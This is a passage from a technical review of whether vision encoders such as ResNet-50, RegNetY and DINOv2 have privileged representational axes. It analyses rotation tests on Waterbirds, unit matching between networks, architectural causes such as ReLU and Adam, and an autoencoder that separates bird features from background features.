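The spreads that Darbinyan and colleagues report don't include this error, because all five classifiers faced the same test images. Adding the test error to the published spreads, and treating the native and rotated results as independent, gives:

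| Encoder | N, native and rotated | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 and 300 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| RegNetY | 350 and 350 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| DINOv2 | 100 and 100 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the ResNet-50 gap clearly exceeds its error, and that gap mixes two values of N. The errors are also rough, because a standard deviation estimated from five values can easily be off by a factor of two. If the values are normally distributed, a reported 1.3 is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.8 to 3.7.

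Pairing the results would make the test more sensitive. Both classifiers are tested on the same images, so only the images on which they disagree affect the gap. Suppose that among 642 waterbirds on land, only the native classifier is right on 30 and only the rotated one is right on 15. The difference is 15 images, or 2.3 points. Its standard error is about √45/642, or 1.0 point, compared with 1.9 if one ignores the pairing. Training sets should be paired too, by training a classifier in each basis on every resampled set and reporting the spread of the differences. Pairing works only if the worst group is the same in both bases, so it is best to report the accuracy of all four groups.

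The published spreads may also leave out variation between rotations. Darbinyan and colleagues describe sampling one rotation matrix and report no spread across rotations. This variation is probably modest in encoders this wide, because any N coordinates of a random rotation keep nearly the same share of a given direction. But a comparison with one rotated copy is weak evidence, however small the other errors are. If the native basis were no different from a random one, it would beat a single rotated copy half the time and all of R copies with probability 1/(R + 1), which is 9% for ten rotations and 5% for nineteen. Ten is therefore a sensible minimum, and de Varda and colleagues used ten per condition in their study of language models.

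Extra rotations take little compute. For ResNet-50, recombining the maps of all 4,795 training images requires about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per rotation, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes.

The choice of N matters too. Darbinyan and colleagues don't state how they chose 100, 300 and 350. If researchers try ten values of N and report the one with the highest test WGA, they partly select for luck. If all ten have the same true WGA and independent errors of 1.8 points, the best will exceed the truth by 2.8 points on average, which is more than the RegNetY gap. Real errors are correlated across values of N, so the bias would be smaller. Choosing N on the validation set avoids this, but the smallest validation groups have only 133 images and a standard error of about 4 points. It is better to fix several values of N in advance, use the same ones in both bases, and report the average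 gap.

### Matching units between networks

The tests so far depend on a score and a bird classifier. Another way to test whether an encoder's axes are special is to train a second network and check whether it learns the same axes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map turns one network's representation into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual coordinates match after reordering and rescaling. Two networks could have perfect weak alignment and still have unrelated axes.

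Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure of the stronger kind of agreement. They show the same images to both networks and compute the correlation between every unit of one and every unit of the other. If the networks are equally wide, they find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation. If the widths differ, they may split a unit's weight among several partners, but every unit within a network must have the same total weight.

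The equal totals prevent a wide network from seeming similar to every other network. In their example, networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units, three matching those of X and three matching those of Y. If each unit in X and Y is paired with its best partner in Z, both networks match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives Z a similarity of only 50% to each, because only half of Z's units have a counterpart in each network.

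Khosla and Williams then rotated one network gradually, using the fractional powers described earlier, and recomputed the score at each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late convolutional layers, whereas it would have stayed level if the axes were arbitrary. It fell for two copies of ResNet20 with different random starting weights, for ResNet20 and VGG16, which have different architectures, and for networks trained on different image datasets. The networks had therefore independently learned some of the same axes.

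Khosla and Williams also compared the final representations of four ImageNet networks, including a ResNet-50, with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Convolutional networks and transformers scored about equally under linear regression, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks were closer to the ventral stream, the brain regions most involved in recognising objects. This would fit with weaker axis alignment in transformers, but the comparison didn't include rotated networks, so other differences could be responsible.

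Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in a larger project. Their conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, preceded a 2026 article in Nature Human Behaviour. They report consistent axes between people, and between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives. The axes also agreed between brains and networks trained on the same sense. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained to match a reference network's axes classified images better than networks trained to avoid them, which suggests the axes may be useful.

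The agreement is far from complete. Nelson and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks separately, aligned their representations as closely as possible, and measured the remaining distance relative to the overall size of the representation. This distance was 0.38 with the best pairing of units and 0.21 with the best rotation. Much of what the two networks share is therefore in directions that don't line up with the units of both.

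Two networks can match poorly even when they represent the same features, because they can mix those features differently, as Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) point out in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If one network has a unit for a single feature and a unit in the other mixes that feature equally with two unrelated ones, the correlation between the two units is 1/√3, or 0.58. If one network groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5), the best pairs share only one of their two features. In the small networks they trained on 64 artificial features, almost every unit's best match was below 0.5. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express each representation with more coordinates, only a few of them active at a time. When they compared these coordinates instead of the units, the match between networks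 rose sharply in the two larger sizes they tried.

Unit matching can show that a network's axes are special, and it needs no masks or labels. Unlike the rotation gap, it doesn't test whether those axes separate spurious features from the object's features. For example, two networks could each have a unit that responds to both ducks and lakes. These units would match very well, but deleting them would remove information about the duck as well as the background.

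### The best rotation as a ceiling

Comparing the native axes with random ones shows whether they are better than chance. Judging how good they are also requires a comparison with the best axes available. De Varda and colleagues searched for these with gradient descent, adjusting a rotation to maximise the match between units of one system and units of another.

The search for a rotation can easily overfit, because a rotation in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million adjustable angles, far more than there are images in Waterbirds. De Varda and colleagues therefore fitted the rotation on one part of their data, used a second part to decide when to stop, and measured the match on a third.

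A study of 12 language models found that their native axes beat random ones consistently but only slightly in comparisons between models (0.27 against 0.25). The native axes were also better at matching linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. But the best rotation did far better than the native axes, and a single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks at once did about as well as a separate rotation for each.

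The match with brain activity shows how to read such results. These are the average correlations when de Varda and colleagues included all the brain locations that respond to language:

| | Random | Native | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second experiment | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both, the native basis is about a third of the way from random to best. The shortfall was larger for comparisons between models and with linguistic features. De Varda and colleagues call such axes "partially canonical". They report that Khosla and colleagues found the native axes of convolutional vision networks to be much closer to their optimum. That makes special axes in ResNet-50 and RegNetY more plausible, though it doesn't show that the background lies along them.

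No one has published a best rotation for the Waterbirds test. The upper bounds that Darbinyan and colleagues computed are a crude substitute, because they use all the coordinates and balanced training data. The native selection covers 28% of the distance from the rotated result to the upper bound in RegNetY at N = 350, and 18% in DINOv2 at N = 100. The error on each percentage is about as large as the percentage itself, so this comparison can't distinguish the two encoders.

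### Kurtosis of the classifier's weights

Another measure looks at how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weights over the coordinates. Kurtosis is a statistic that is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. For d weights that average zero, it is

d × (sum of w⁴) / (sum of w²)² − 3

The subtraction of 3 sets the value for a normal distribution to zero. With 2,048 coordinates, the results are:

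| Weights of the classifier | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| One coordinate only | over 2,000 |
| Ten coordinates equally | about 200 |
| 100 coordinates equally, half with negative signs | about 17 |
| A random direction | about 0, give or take 0.2 |
| All coordinates equally, half with negative signs | −2 |

Random directions have a low value, so even a background classifier that relied on 100 coordinates would stand out clearly. De Varda and colleagues trained linear models to predict linguistic features from standardised units, then compared the kurtosis of the weights in the native basis with that in ten random rotations. The weights were more concentrated in the native basis in all 12 language models.

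For Waterbirds, one would train a background classifier on standardised coordinates, using equal numbers of images from each group. A small penalty on squared weights is advisable because it makes the best-fitting weights unique. High kurtosis in the weights is a reason to try deleting the coordinates with large weights, but some of these may only cancel out information about the bird in other coordinates. One therefore has to retrain the classifier on the remaining coordinates to check whether they still predict the background.

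### What different results would mean

In the table, "the score helps" means that the best N coordinates have a higher WGA than random sets of N coordinates in the same basis. On the published evidence, ResNet-50 could belong in any of the first three rows, and DINOv2 could belong in either of the two rows where the score helps in neither basis.

| Result | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The score helps more in the native basis, and the background is harder to decode from the kept coordinates than from random sets of the same size | The background is at least partly axis-aligned |
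| The score helps more in the native basis, but the background is as easy to decode from the kept coordinates as from random sets | The bird is probably axis-aligned; the background may not be |
| There is a gap with the foreground score, but none with a score built from the background label | The native axes separate birds from scenery, but not land from water |
| Deleting a few low scorers raises WGA in the native basis, but not after rotation | A few coordinates hold much of the background, and deleting them is practical |
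| The score helps equally in both bases | The score is useful, but the native axes aren't special for this purpose |
| The score helps in neither basis, and a planted background axis ranks near the bottom | The native coordinates probably mix bird and background |
| The score helps in neither basis, and a planted background axis ranks no lower than others | The score doesn't work in this encoder, so the test is uninformative |
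| Random sets of N do better in the native basis than after rotation | Part of the gap has nothing to do with the score |
| Units match those of other networks better in the native basis, but there is no rotation gap despite a working score | The axes are special, but the background isn't concentrated along them |

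## Why some encoders would favour their own coordinates

A rotation gap is easier to believe if something in the network could have caused it. If the same architecture could output Qz instead of z, for any rotation Q, just by having different weights, and would do equally well in training, then neither the architecture nor the training objective would favour features that line up with the axes. The next layer is usually linear, as it is in ResNet-50, RegNetY and DINOv2, so it can undo the rotation. The three encoders differ in whether the layers before the output can produce Qz.

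### Operations on single coordinates

**ReLU**, the activation function in both convolutional networks, sets every negative coordinate to zero. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, give the condition under which a matrix M can pass through an activation function σ without changing what the network computes: M⁻¹σ(Mx) = σ(x) for every x. Reordering the coordinates always meets this condition. With ReLU, so does multiplying each coordinate by a positive number. A rotation that mixes coordinates doesn't, as two inputs show:

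| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Native coordinates | (−1, 0.5) | (−2, 1) |
| ReLU in the native basis | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| Coordinates after the 45-degree change of axes | (−0.35, −1.06) | (−0.71, −2.12) |
| ReLU in the new basis | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the new basis, ReLU makes the two inputs identical, and no later layer can tell them apart.

**Batch normalisation** subtracts each coordinate's mean over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1. Normalising gives both a variance of 1. If we rotate by 45 degrees first, both have a variance of 5, so normalising divides both by √5. Rotating back then gives variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and the ratio is still 9 to 1. Batch normalisation singles out the axes only during training, because afterwards the means and standard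 deviations are fixed and a neighbouring linear layer can absorb the whole operation.

**Dropout** sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training and scales up the rest. It breaks the symmetry too, but may work against alignment. At a 50% dropout rate, a feature along one coordinate is either doubled or lost, while the strength of a feature spread evenly over 100 coordinates varies by only about 10%.

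**Average pooling** averages each coordinate over all positions in the image. Pooling alone doesn't break the symmetry, because averaging rotated vectors gives the same result as rotating their average. But when pooling follows a ReLU, the averages can't be negative, which rules out many rotations. For example, the 45-degree change of axes turns (0, 2) into (1.41, −1.41), which such a network can't output because the second coordinate is negative.

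In the standard ResNet-50, the last block applies batch normalisation, adds the block's input, applies ReLU and averages over a 7 × 7 grid of positions. RegNetY ends with the same steps, and neither network has dropout before its classifier. Batch normalisation and ReLU therefore act on the same coordinates that Darbinyan and colleagues ranked.

The averaging weakens the restriction somewhat. A pooled coordinate is zero only if ReLU set it to zero at all 49 positions, and a representation without zeros, such as (2, 1), can rotate by a few degrees and stay positive. So non-negative outputs alone don't determine the axes of ResNet-50.

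### Experiments with rotated activation functions

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network can adapt to a rotation just before its activation function. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then rotated the first layer's values before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They repeated this for each later layer in turn.

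Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating only one layer at a time also did clear damage, and rotating deeper layers did more.

By contrast, Zhou and colleagues rotated the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers, retrained the last three layers and lost almost no accuracy. The difference is probably due to where the rotation was applied, since a linear layer can undo a rotation unless a ReLU between the two has destroyed information. Darbinyan and colleagues rotated after the last ReLU, so a classifier that uses all the coordinates loses no information.

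This experiment shows that the computation depends on the axes, but not that any axis stands for a recognisable feature. Many different sets of axes also seem to work. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20 networks from different random starting weights and looked for the best one-to-one pairing of their neurons. The quality of the match barely changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

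Khosla and Williams found that rotating one of two separately trained ResNet20 networks made their units match less well. This is compatible with most neurons lacking a close counterpart in the other network, because the two networks can still share more of their axes than chance would produce.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) gives more direct evidence that the activation function causes alignment. Bird changed the function's axes and checked whether the representations aligned with the new ones. The experiments used autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and applied tanh along chosen directions instead of the usual coordinates. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. Bird then rotated a pointer through the planes between pairs of these directions and counted how many representations lay within about 26 degrees of it.

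After training, the counts peaked at the directions of the activation function rather than at the ordinary coordinates. No activation function came before the measured layer, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights. The clustering varied between planes, with the peaks containing about 90% of the images in some and almost none in many others.

A follow-up by Bird (2025), *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that has no preferred axes:

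f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) × x/‖x‖

The symmetric version of tanh shortens a vector without changing its direction. For example, it maps (3, 4) to (0.60, 0.80), while ordinary tanh maps it to (0.995, 0.999), which is 8 degrees off the original direction. Representations tended to form separate clusters with ordinary tanh and to stay continuous with the symmetric version. A similar comparison with variants of leaky ReLU gave the same pattern.

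Because Bird changed only the activation function, these experiments are good evidence of cause and effect. But the networks were small and were trained to reconstruct simple images. ReLU plausibly has the same effect in ResNet-50 and RegNetY, but this is still an inference.

### Coordinates that stand out in transformers

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or image patch. Each block reads the list through one matrix, does its computation, and adds the result back through another matrix. The running sum is called the residual stream. A transformer's activation functions act only inside the blocks, whereas ResNet-50 applies a ReLU to the running sum after every block. Rotating a transformer's residual stream, and adjusting all the reading and writing matrices to match, therefore doesn't change the function the model computes. The stream's coordinates should then be no more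 meaningful than random directions.

In practice, a few coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have far larger values than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied this in a language model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. To measure the effect without a threshold, they computed the kurtosis of each token's coordinates (with no 3 subtracted), which should be about 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

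They then tested possible causes:

- **Layer normalisation** has a separate learned scale for each coordinate. They replaced it with a version that has one shared scale and doesn't subtract the mean. The large values remained.
- **Numerical precision** could matter if rounding errors depend on the axes. They rotated a trained model, and its loss barely changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks, and these performed as well as the original.

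In the models trained with rotations, kurtosis in the residual stream fell to 3 when every block used the same rotation, but it stayed high in the basis in which the blocks computed. When every block had its own rotation, only small traces of high kurtosis remained. Large values therefore seem to arise when many layers work in the same basis. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed them to Adam, the optimiser.

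The path Adam takes depends on the choice of axes. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the parameter by −η × m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. In the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient. For a gradient of (0.6, 0.8), gradient descent moves along the gradient, but Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient is (1, 0), Adam moves along the gradient too.

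Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the explanation by training a language model with 12 million parameters twice. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the value for random directions with Adam but stayed close to that value with SGD and momentum, even though the SGD run took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

A larger set of experiments by Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, suggests that Adam isn't the only possible cause. They built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients, computes its averages in the rotated basis, and rotates the resulting step back. These are results for a language model with 130 million parameters:

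| Optimiser | Scales in the normalisation layers | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | 245 |
| Adam | One shared | 140 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | One shared | 3.2 |
| Rotated Adam | One shared | 3.0 |
| Rotated Adam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | 188 |

All of these models used a modified attention function that lets a model attend to nothing. With the usual function, a model trained with rotated Adam and a shared scale still had a kurtosis of 323. Neither rotating Adam nor removing the separate scales is enough on its own to remove the effect. Elhage and colleagues had shown only that the separate scales aren't necessary for it.

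There is little comparable evidence from image models. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that SGD produced fewer outlying coordinates than Adam in a simple image classifier, where both optimisers learned at similar speeds. It also reports that raising Adam's ε reduced the outliers in transformers. This fits the explanation, because a large ε makes the divisor √v + ε more similar across parameters.

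*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that Adam's dependence on the axes matters in models that use two matrices only through their product. Gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon lack this dependence. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation within each attention head. The pairs stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged in the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

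None of this shows that Adam aligns meaningful features with the axes. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates stood out whatever the input, and suspect that these coordinates don't represent anything in it. A coordinate with a large but nearly constant value doesn't help a bird classifier, and deleting it would remove little background information. Caples and Neuhaus say it is an open question how Adam aligns features with coordinates. De Varda and colleagues found that the axis preference of language models grows during training, which is at least consistent with the optimiser playing a role.

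The optimiser also can't explain the contrast between the encoders. ResNet-50 is usually trained with SGD, whereas DINOv2 was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. If the optimiser were the main cause, DINOv2 should favour its own coordinates more than ResNet-50 does, but the rotation test gave clearer evidence of alignment in ResNet-50.

### DINOv2 and losses without preferred axes

DINOv2's last step is a layer normalisation. For each image, it computes

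γᵢ × (zᵢ − m)/s + βᵢ

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the image's 768 coordinates, and γᵢ and βᵢ are learned. Subtracting m removes the part of z that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), an equal mixture of all coordinates. This singles out one direction, but it isn't an axis. Dividing by s only changes the vector's length. The scales γᵢ do act on single coordinates, but like batch normalisation after training, they are something the next layer can absorb. And unlike ReLU, layer normalisation allows negative outputs.

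According to *DINOv2* (2023), during training a small network called a head turns the encoder's output into a list of scores, and the main loss compares these with scores from a slowly changing copy of the network. The head's first linear layer can compensate for any rotation of the output, leaving the scores and the loss unchanged. A second loss makes the same comparison for image patches, using its own head. A third term spreads the representations apart, but it depends only on the distances between them after each is scaled to length 1, and rotation preserves those distances too.

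The ViT-B/14 in the rotation test learned from the largest DINOv2 model instead of from a copy of itself. The larger model has 1,536 coordinates, twice as many as ViT-B/14. Training can't have passed on the larger model's axes directly, because the loss compares the models' scores rather than their coordinates.

DINOv2's architecture and loss therefore do little to favour particular axes of its output. Some coordinates could still stand out, as they do in language models, because of the optimiser, the scales in layer normalisation or LayerScale, which multiplies each coordinate of a block's output by a learned factor before the output is added to the residual stream. No one has tested this in DINOv2.

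Many other self-supervised methods use contrastive losses, which have the same symmetry for a simpler reason. They pull together the representations of two altered versions of one image and push apart those of different images. A typical loss for an image is

−log[exp(f·f⁺) / (exp(f·f⁺) + Σ exp(f·f⁻))]

where f and f⁺ represent the two versions and each f⁻ represents another image. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove, any loss that depends only on such inner products is unchanged when we rotate all the representations. *CCAR* (2026) points out that this includes supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to decide which images belong together. So the symmetry isn't specific to self-supervision.

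Wang and colleagues broke the symmetry by adding a ReLU to the end of the network. Without it, dissimilar images can have representations such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose inner product is zero because the positive and negative terms cancel. With the ReLU, no coordinate can be negative, so the inner product is zero only when the two images have no active coordinate in common. Training therefore pushes dissimilar images onto different coordinates. In their experiments, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for any given image, and the images that activated a coordinate belonged to the same class more often than with the ordinary loss. In one case, the ReLU also left 86 of the 512 coordinates inactive for every image.

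Of these experiments, this one best matches the difference between ResNet-50 and DINOv2, because it adds a ReLU at the output of an image encoder. The ResNet-50 trained with SimSiam, which belongs to one of the untested pairs, also ends in ReLU and averaging. If those steps cause alignment, its rotation gap should be similar to the supervised ResNet-50's.

The explanation for the three encoders thus combines proofs, measurements in other networks, and inferences:

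| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A rotation before ReLU changes what a network computes | Proved |
| ResNet-50 and RegNetY apply ReLU to their output coordinates; DINOv2 doesn't | Follows from their designs |
| Representations line up with the axes of the activation function | Measured in small autoencoders |
| ReLU causes the rotation gap in ResNet-50 and RegNetY | Inferred |
| Rotating DINOv2's output needn't change its training loss | Follows from the loss and the head |
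| Adam and separate normalisation scales make coordinates stand out | Measured, mostly in language models |
| They do so in DINOv2 | Inferred |
| The lack of a final ReLU explains DINOv2's weaker result | Inferred |

### Special axes can still mix features

Even if ReLU makes the axes of ResNet-50 special, superposition can make one coordinate respond to several features. A space with 2,048 coordinates has at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, and an encoder that must recognise many objects, materials and scenes may need to represent more features than that.

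ReLU can make superposition easier. In the toy network that arranged five features as a pentagon in two coordinates, a single active feature with strength 1 also produces readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. If the next layer subtracts 0.31 from every reading and applies ReLU, those four readings become zero and the active feature's reading is 0.69. The network can therefore use overlapping directions as long as few features are active at once.

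DINOv2 ViT-B/14 has 768 coordinates, the fewest of the three encoders, so its features may have to share coordinates more. This could also explain its weaker result, independently of ReLU or self-supervision.

Coordinates can also mix features because the mixture is useful. ImageNet has a class for drakes, and photographs of drakes often show water. A coordinate that responds to both the bird and the water can help predict that class, so separating them would do little to reduce the pretraining loss. The axis would then line up with "duck on water", which is useful for ImageNet but harmful for Waterbirds.

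### Do hard tasks force networks to share axes?

Yamins and Nayebi offer a theory of why separately trained networks might end up with the same axes. It relies on the bend that ReLU puts in a function where a coordinate crosses zero. Suppose one network computes ReLU(z₁) and another computes ReLU(0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂). The first function bends along the line z₁ = 0 and the second along a different line. A linear map can rescale and combine these outputs, but it can't turn one bend into the other. So if two networks' activations are linearly related both just before a ReLU and at the next layer, the coordinates that the task uses must match, apart from their order and scale.

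A coordinate counts as used if it is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer depends on it. If a layer of width d needs at least m used coordinates to solve the task, at least a fraction m/d of the coordinates must match. For example, if a task needed 1,500 of 2,048 coordinates, at least 73% would have to match. Harder tasks have a larger m. By a second theorem, if networks without redundant units match linearly at the last layer, the axes of their earlier layers must also match, except in rare cases.

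It is unclear whether real networks meet these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi haven't measured m for any of them or established how closely trained networks approach the required lack of redundancy. The poor match that Brown and colleagues found doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because a ResNet20 widened 32-fold has far more coordinates than CIFAR-10 probably needs.

The theory fits the contrast between the encoders. Its result about matching axes applies to layers with ReLU but not to a transformer's residual stream, from which DINOv2's output comes. The result also applies to the hidden coordinates inside each transformer block (3,072 in a ViT-B), although the proofs cover only ReLU and a smooth variant. A rotation test on those coordinates could therefore find alignment in DINOv2 even if its output has none.

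## Removing spurious information when deleting coordinates is not enough

Deleting coordinates left ResNet-50's WGA 15 points below its upper bound and barely changed DINOv2's. A user's other options depend on the encoder and on whether the training images come with masks that show where the bird is, labels that give the background, or neither. Methods that keep or delete single coordinates should work best where the rotation test found a clear gap, as in ResNet-50, while methods that learn new directions don't need such a gap.

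When only masks are available, the foreground score is the main tool. A label such as "land" or "water" makes more effective methods possible, and is usually easier to get than a mask because a person can assign it at a glance.

### An autoencoder that separates bird from background

Linear classifiers can predict both the bird and the background from z, so Darbinyan and colleagues suspected that the two are mixed linearly and that another linear map could separate them. This is plausible because Kirichenko and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, the class score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird on plain grey and for the background without the bird.

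The group-aware autoencoder of Darbinyan and colleagues has a linear encoder that turns z into three lists of numbers, whose lengths add up to d:

- **The label part**, z_y, from which a linear layer predicts the type of bird.
- **The background part**, z_c, from which another linear layer predicts land or water.
- **The remainder**, z_n, which holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct z.

A linear decoder combines all three into a reconstruction ẑ. Training minimises

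L = CE(label) + CE + 10 × ‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 × HSIC(z_y, z_c)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It is close to 0 for confident correct predictions and 0.69 when the model gives two classes equal probability. The reconstruction term discourages the encoder from discarding information. The last term rewards the encoder for leaving the background out of the label part. The other three terms alone wouldn't keep it out, because they only reward including information.

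HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. To compute it, one measures how similar each pair of images is in z_y and again in z_c, centres both sets of similarities, multiplies them pair by pair and averages the products. The result is large if images that are similar in one part tend to be similar in the other. If similarity is an inner product, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of z_y and every coordinate of z_c. If similarity falls off with distance like a bell curve, HSIC is zero only if the two parts are completely independent. Darbinyan and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

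They trained the autoencoder on an upsampled training set, in which images from the rare groups are repeated until all four groups are the same size. This is necessary because bird and background are dependent in the original set, so even a correct separation would be penalized. Suppose the encoder separates them perfectly, with z_y = y and z_c = b, where y and b are +1 or −1 as before. In the original set, the covariance of y and b is 0.64, so the inner-product version of HSIC is 0.41 and the penalty is about 21, or thirty times the loss from random guessing. The encoder could avoid this penalty with z_y = y − 0.84b, which is uncorrelated with b in this set. But this label part depends on the background almost as much as on the bird, and it gives the two common groups nearly the same value (0.16 and −0.16). When the groups are the same size, y and b are uncorrelated, and the correct separation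 has no penalty.

However, upsampling only repeats existing images. Each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land has to appear about 62 times to match the largest group, so the encoder may learn accidental details of those images.

After training the autoencoder, Darbinyan and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the label part. The encoder is also linear, so the encoder and classifier together are still a linear classifier on z, and the autoencoder only limits which directions the classifier can use.

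### Results, with and without PCA

These are the WGAs in percent:

| | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates of z | 60.2 ± 1.8 | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 88.5 ± 0.9 |
| First 20 principal components of z | 51.3 ± 2.0 | 74.6 ± 1.7 | 80.6 ± 1.4 |
| Label part | 78.7 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.9 | 93.5 ± 0.4 |
| First 20 principal components of the label part | 81.7 ± 1.1 | 90.4 ± 1.7 | 94.0 ± 0.8 |
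| Upper bound | 82.9 ± 3.9 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 94.6 ± 1.1 |

Combining the label part with PCA closed about 95% of the WGA gap between the baseline and the upper bound in ResNet-50, 90% in DINOv2 and 65% in RegNetY.

PCA lowers WGA when applied to z but raises it when applied to the label part. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whatever they represent. If the background has a standard deviation of 5 in z and the bird 1, PCA keeps the background first. If the encoder shrinks the background tenfold in the label part, its standard deviation falls to 0.5, and PCA keeps the bird first. Darbinyan and colleagues tried PCA on the label part because they expected the encoder to shrink the background.

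In RegNetY, most of the improvement from PCA came from something other than dropping components. WGA was already 89.7% with PCA that apparently kept every component. Keeping every component only changes the axes, but if there are more coordinates than training images, a change of axes or scale can affect which classifier the optimiser reaches. In ResNet-50, keeping every component left WGA at 78.7%, so the rise to 81.7% did come from dropping components.

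### What the autoencoder adds to the question of alignment

The DINOv2 result is the most informative. A linear map raised WGA by 5 points, whereas keeping the best-scoring native coordinates gave no clear gain. So DINOv2's representation contains directions that are informative about the bird and mostly free of the background, but they don't seem to lie along coordinates that can be found with the foreground score.

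But the comparison is uneven because the autoencoder had a background label for every training image and a balanced training set. Selection by foreground score had masks but no background labels, and its classifiers trained on skewed data. So some of the 5 points may come from the labels rather than the new directions. It would help to compare against an ordinary linear classifier trained on the upsampled set, and against native coordinates selected by a score based on the background labels, but Darbinyan and colleagues report neither baseline.

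They did compute foreground scores for the autoencoder's own coordinates. The table gives the WGA with the 20 highest-scoring ones:

| Chosen from | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label part only | 81.0 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| All three parts | 81.0 | 88.9 | 83.8 |

In the convolutional networks, the two rows agree in every reported digit, including the standard deviations, so the 20 highest-scoring coordinates were almost certainly the same both times, all from the label part. In DINOv2, at least some of the top 20 came from elsewhere, so the foreground score didn't reliably pick out the label part even after the autoencoder had isolated it. Noisy attribution maps could explain this. It could also be harmless, because the remainder may contain properties of the bird, such as its pose, that involve bird pixels but don't reveal its type.

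The score was still of some use in DINOv2. The best 100 coordinates from all three parts had a WGA of 90.6%, compared with 79.8% for the best 100 native coordinates. This suggests that selection failed in the native basis at least partly because its coordinates mix bird and background. However, the encoder may also have given the label part larger values, and the foreground score tends to be higher for large coordinates. Testing random sets of 100 encoded coordinates would show how much the score contributed.

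RegNetY's label part did no better than its best 350 native coordinates, which reached 88.0%. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that its features were already disentangled. But both results are at least 6 points below the upper bound, so neither approach fully separated bird and background. The autoencoder may instead have worked less well for RegNetY, because its encoder matrix has about 55 million weights, compared with 4.2 million for ResNet-50 and 0.6 million for DINOv2, and all three were trained on the same 4,795 images.

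In ResNet-50, part of the gain is unexplained. A classifier on all three parts together should do about as well as one on z, but its WGA was 6 points higher. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the encoder lost some information, which happened to include some of the background. Or the encoder may have changed the relative scale of different directions, which can affect a classifier trained without a penalty. Either way, about a third of the 18.5-point gain from the label part didn't require separating the parts.

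The autoencoder itself doesn't depend on the native axes. If we replace z with Qz, an encoder that first undoes the rotation and a decoder that reapplies it give exactly the same loss. The autoencoder should therefore work about equally well on a rotated copy of z, apart from chance differences in training.

### Balanced retraining and the L1 penalty

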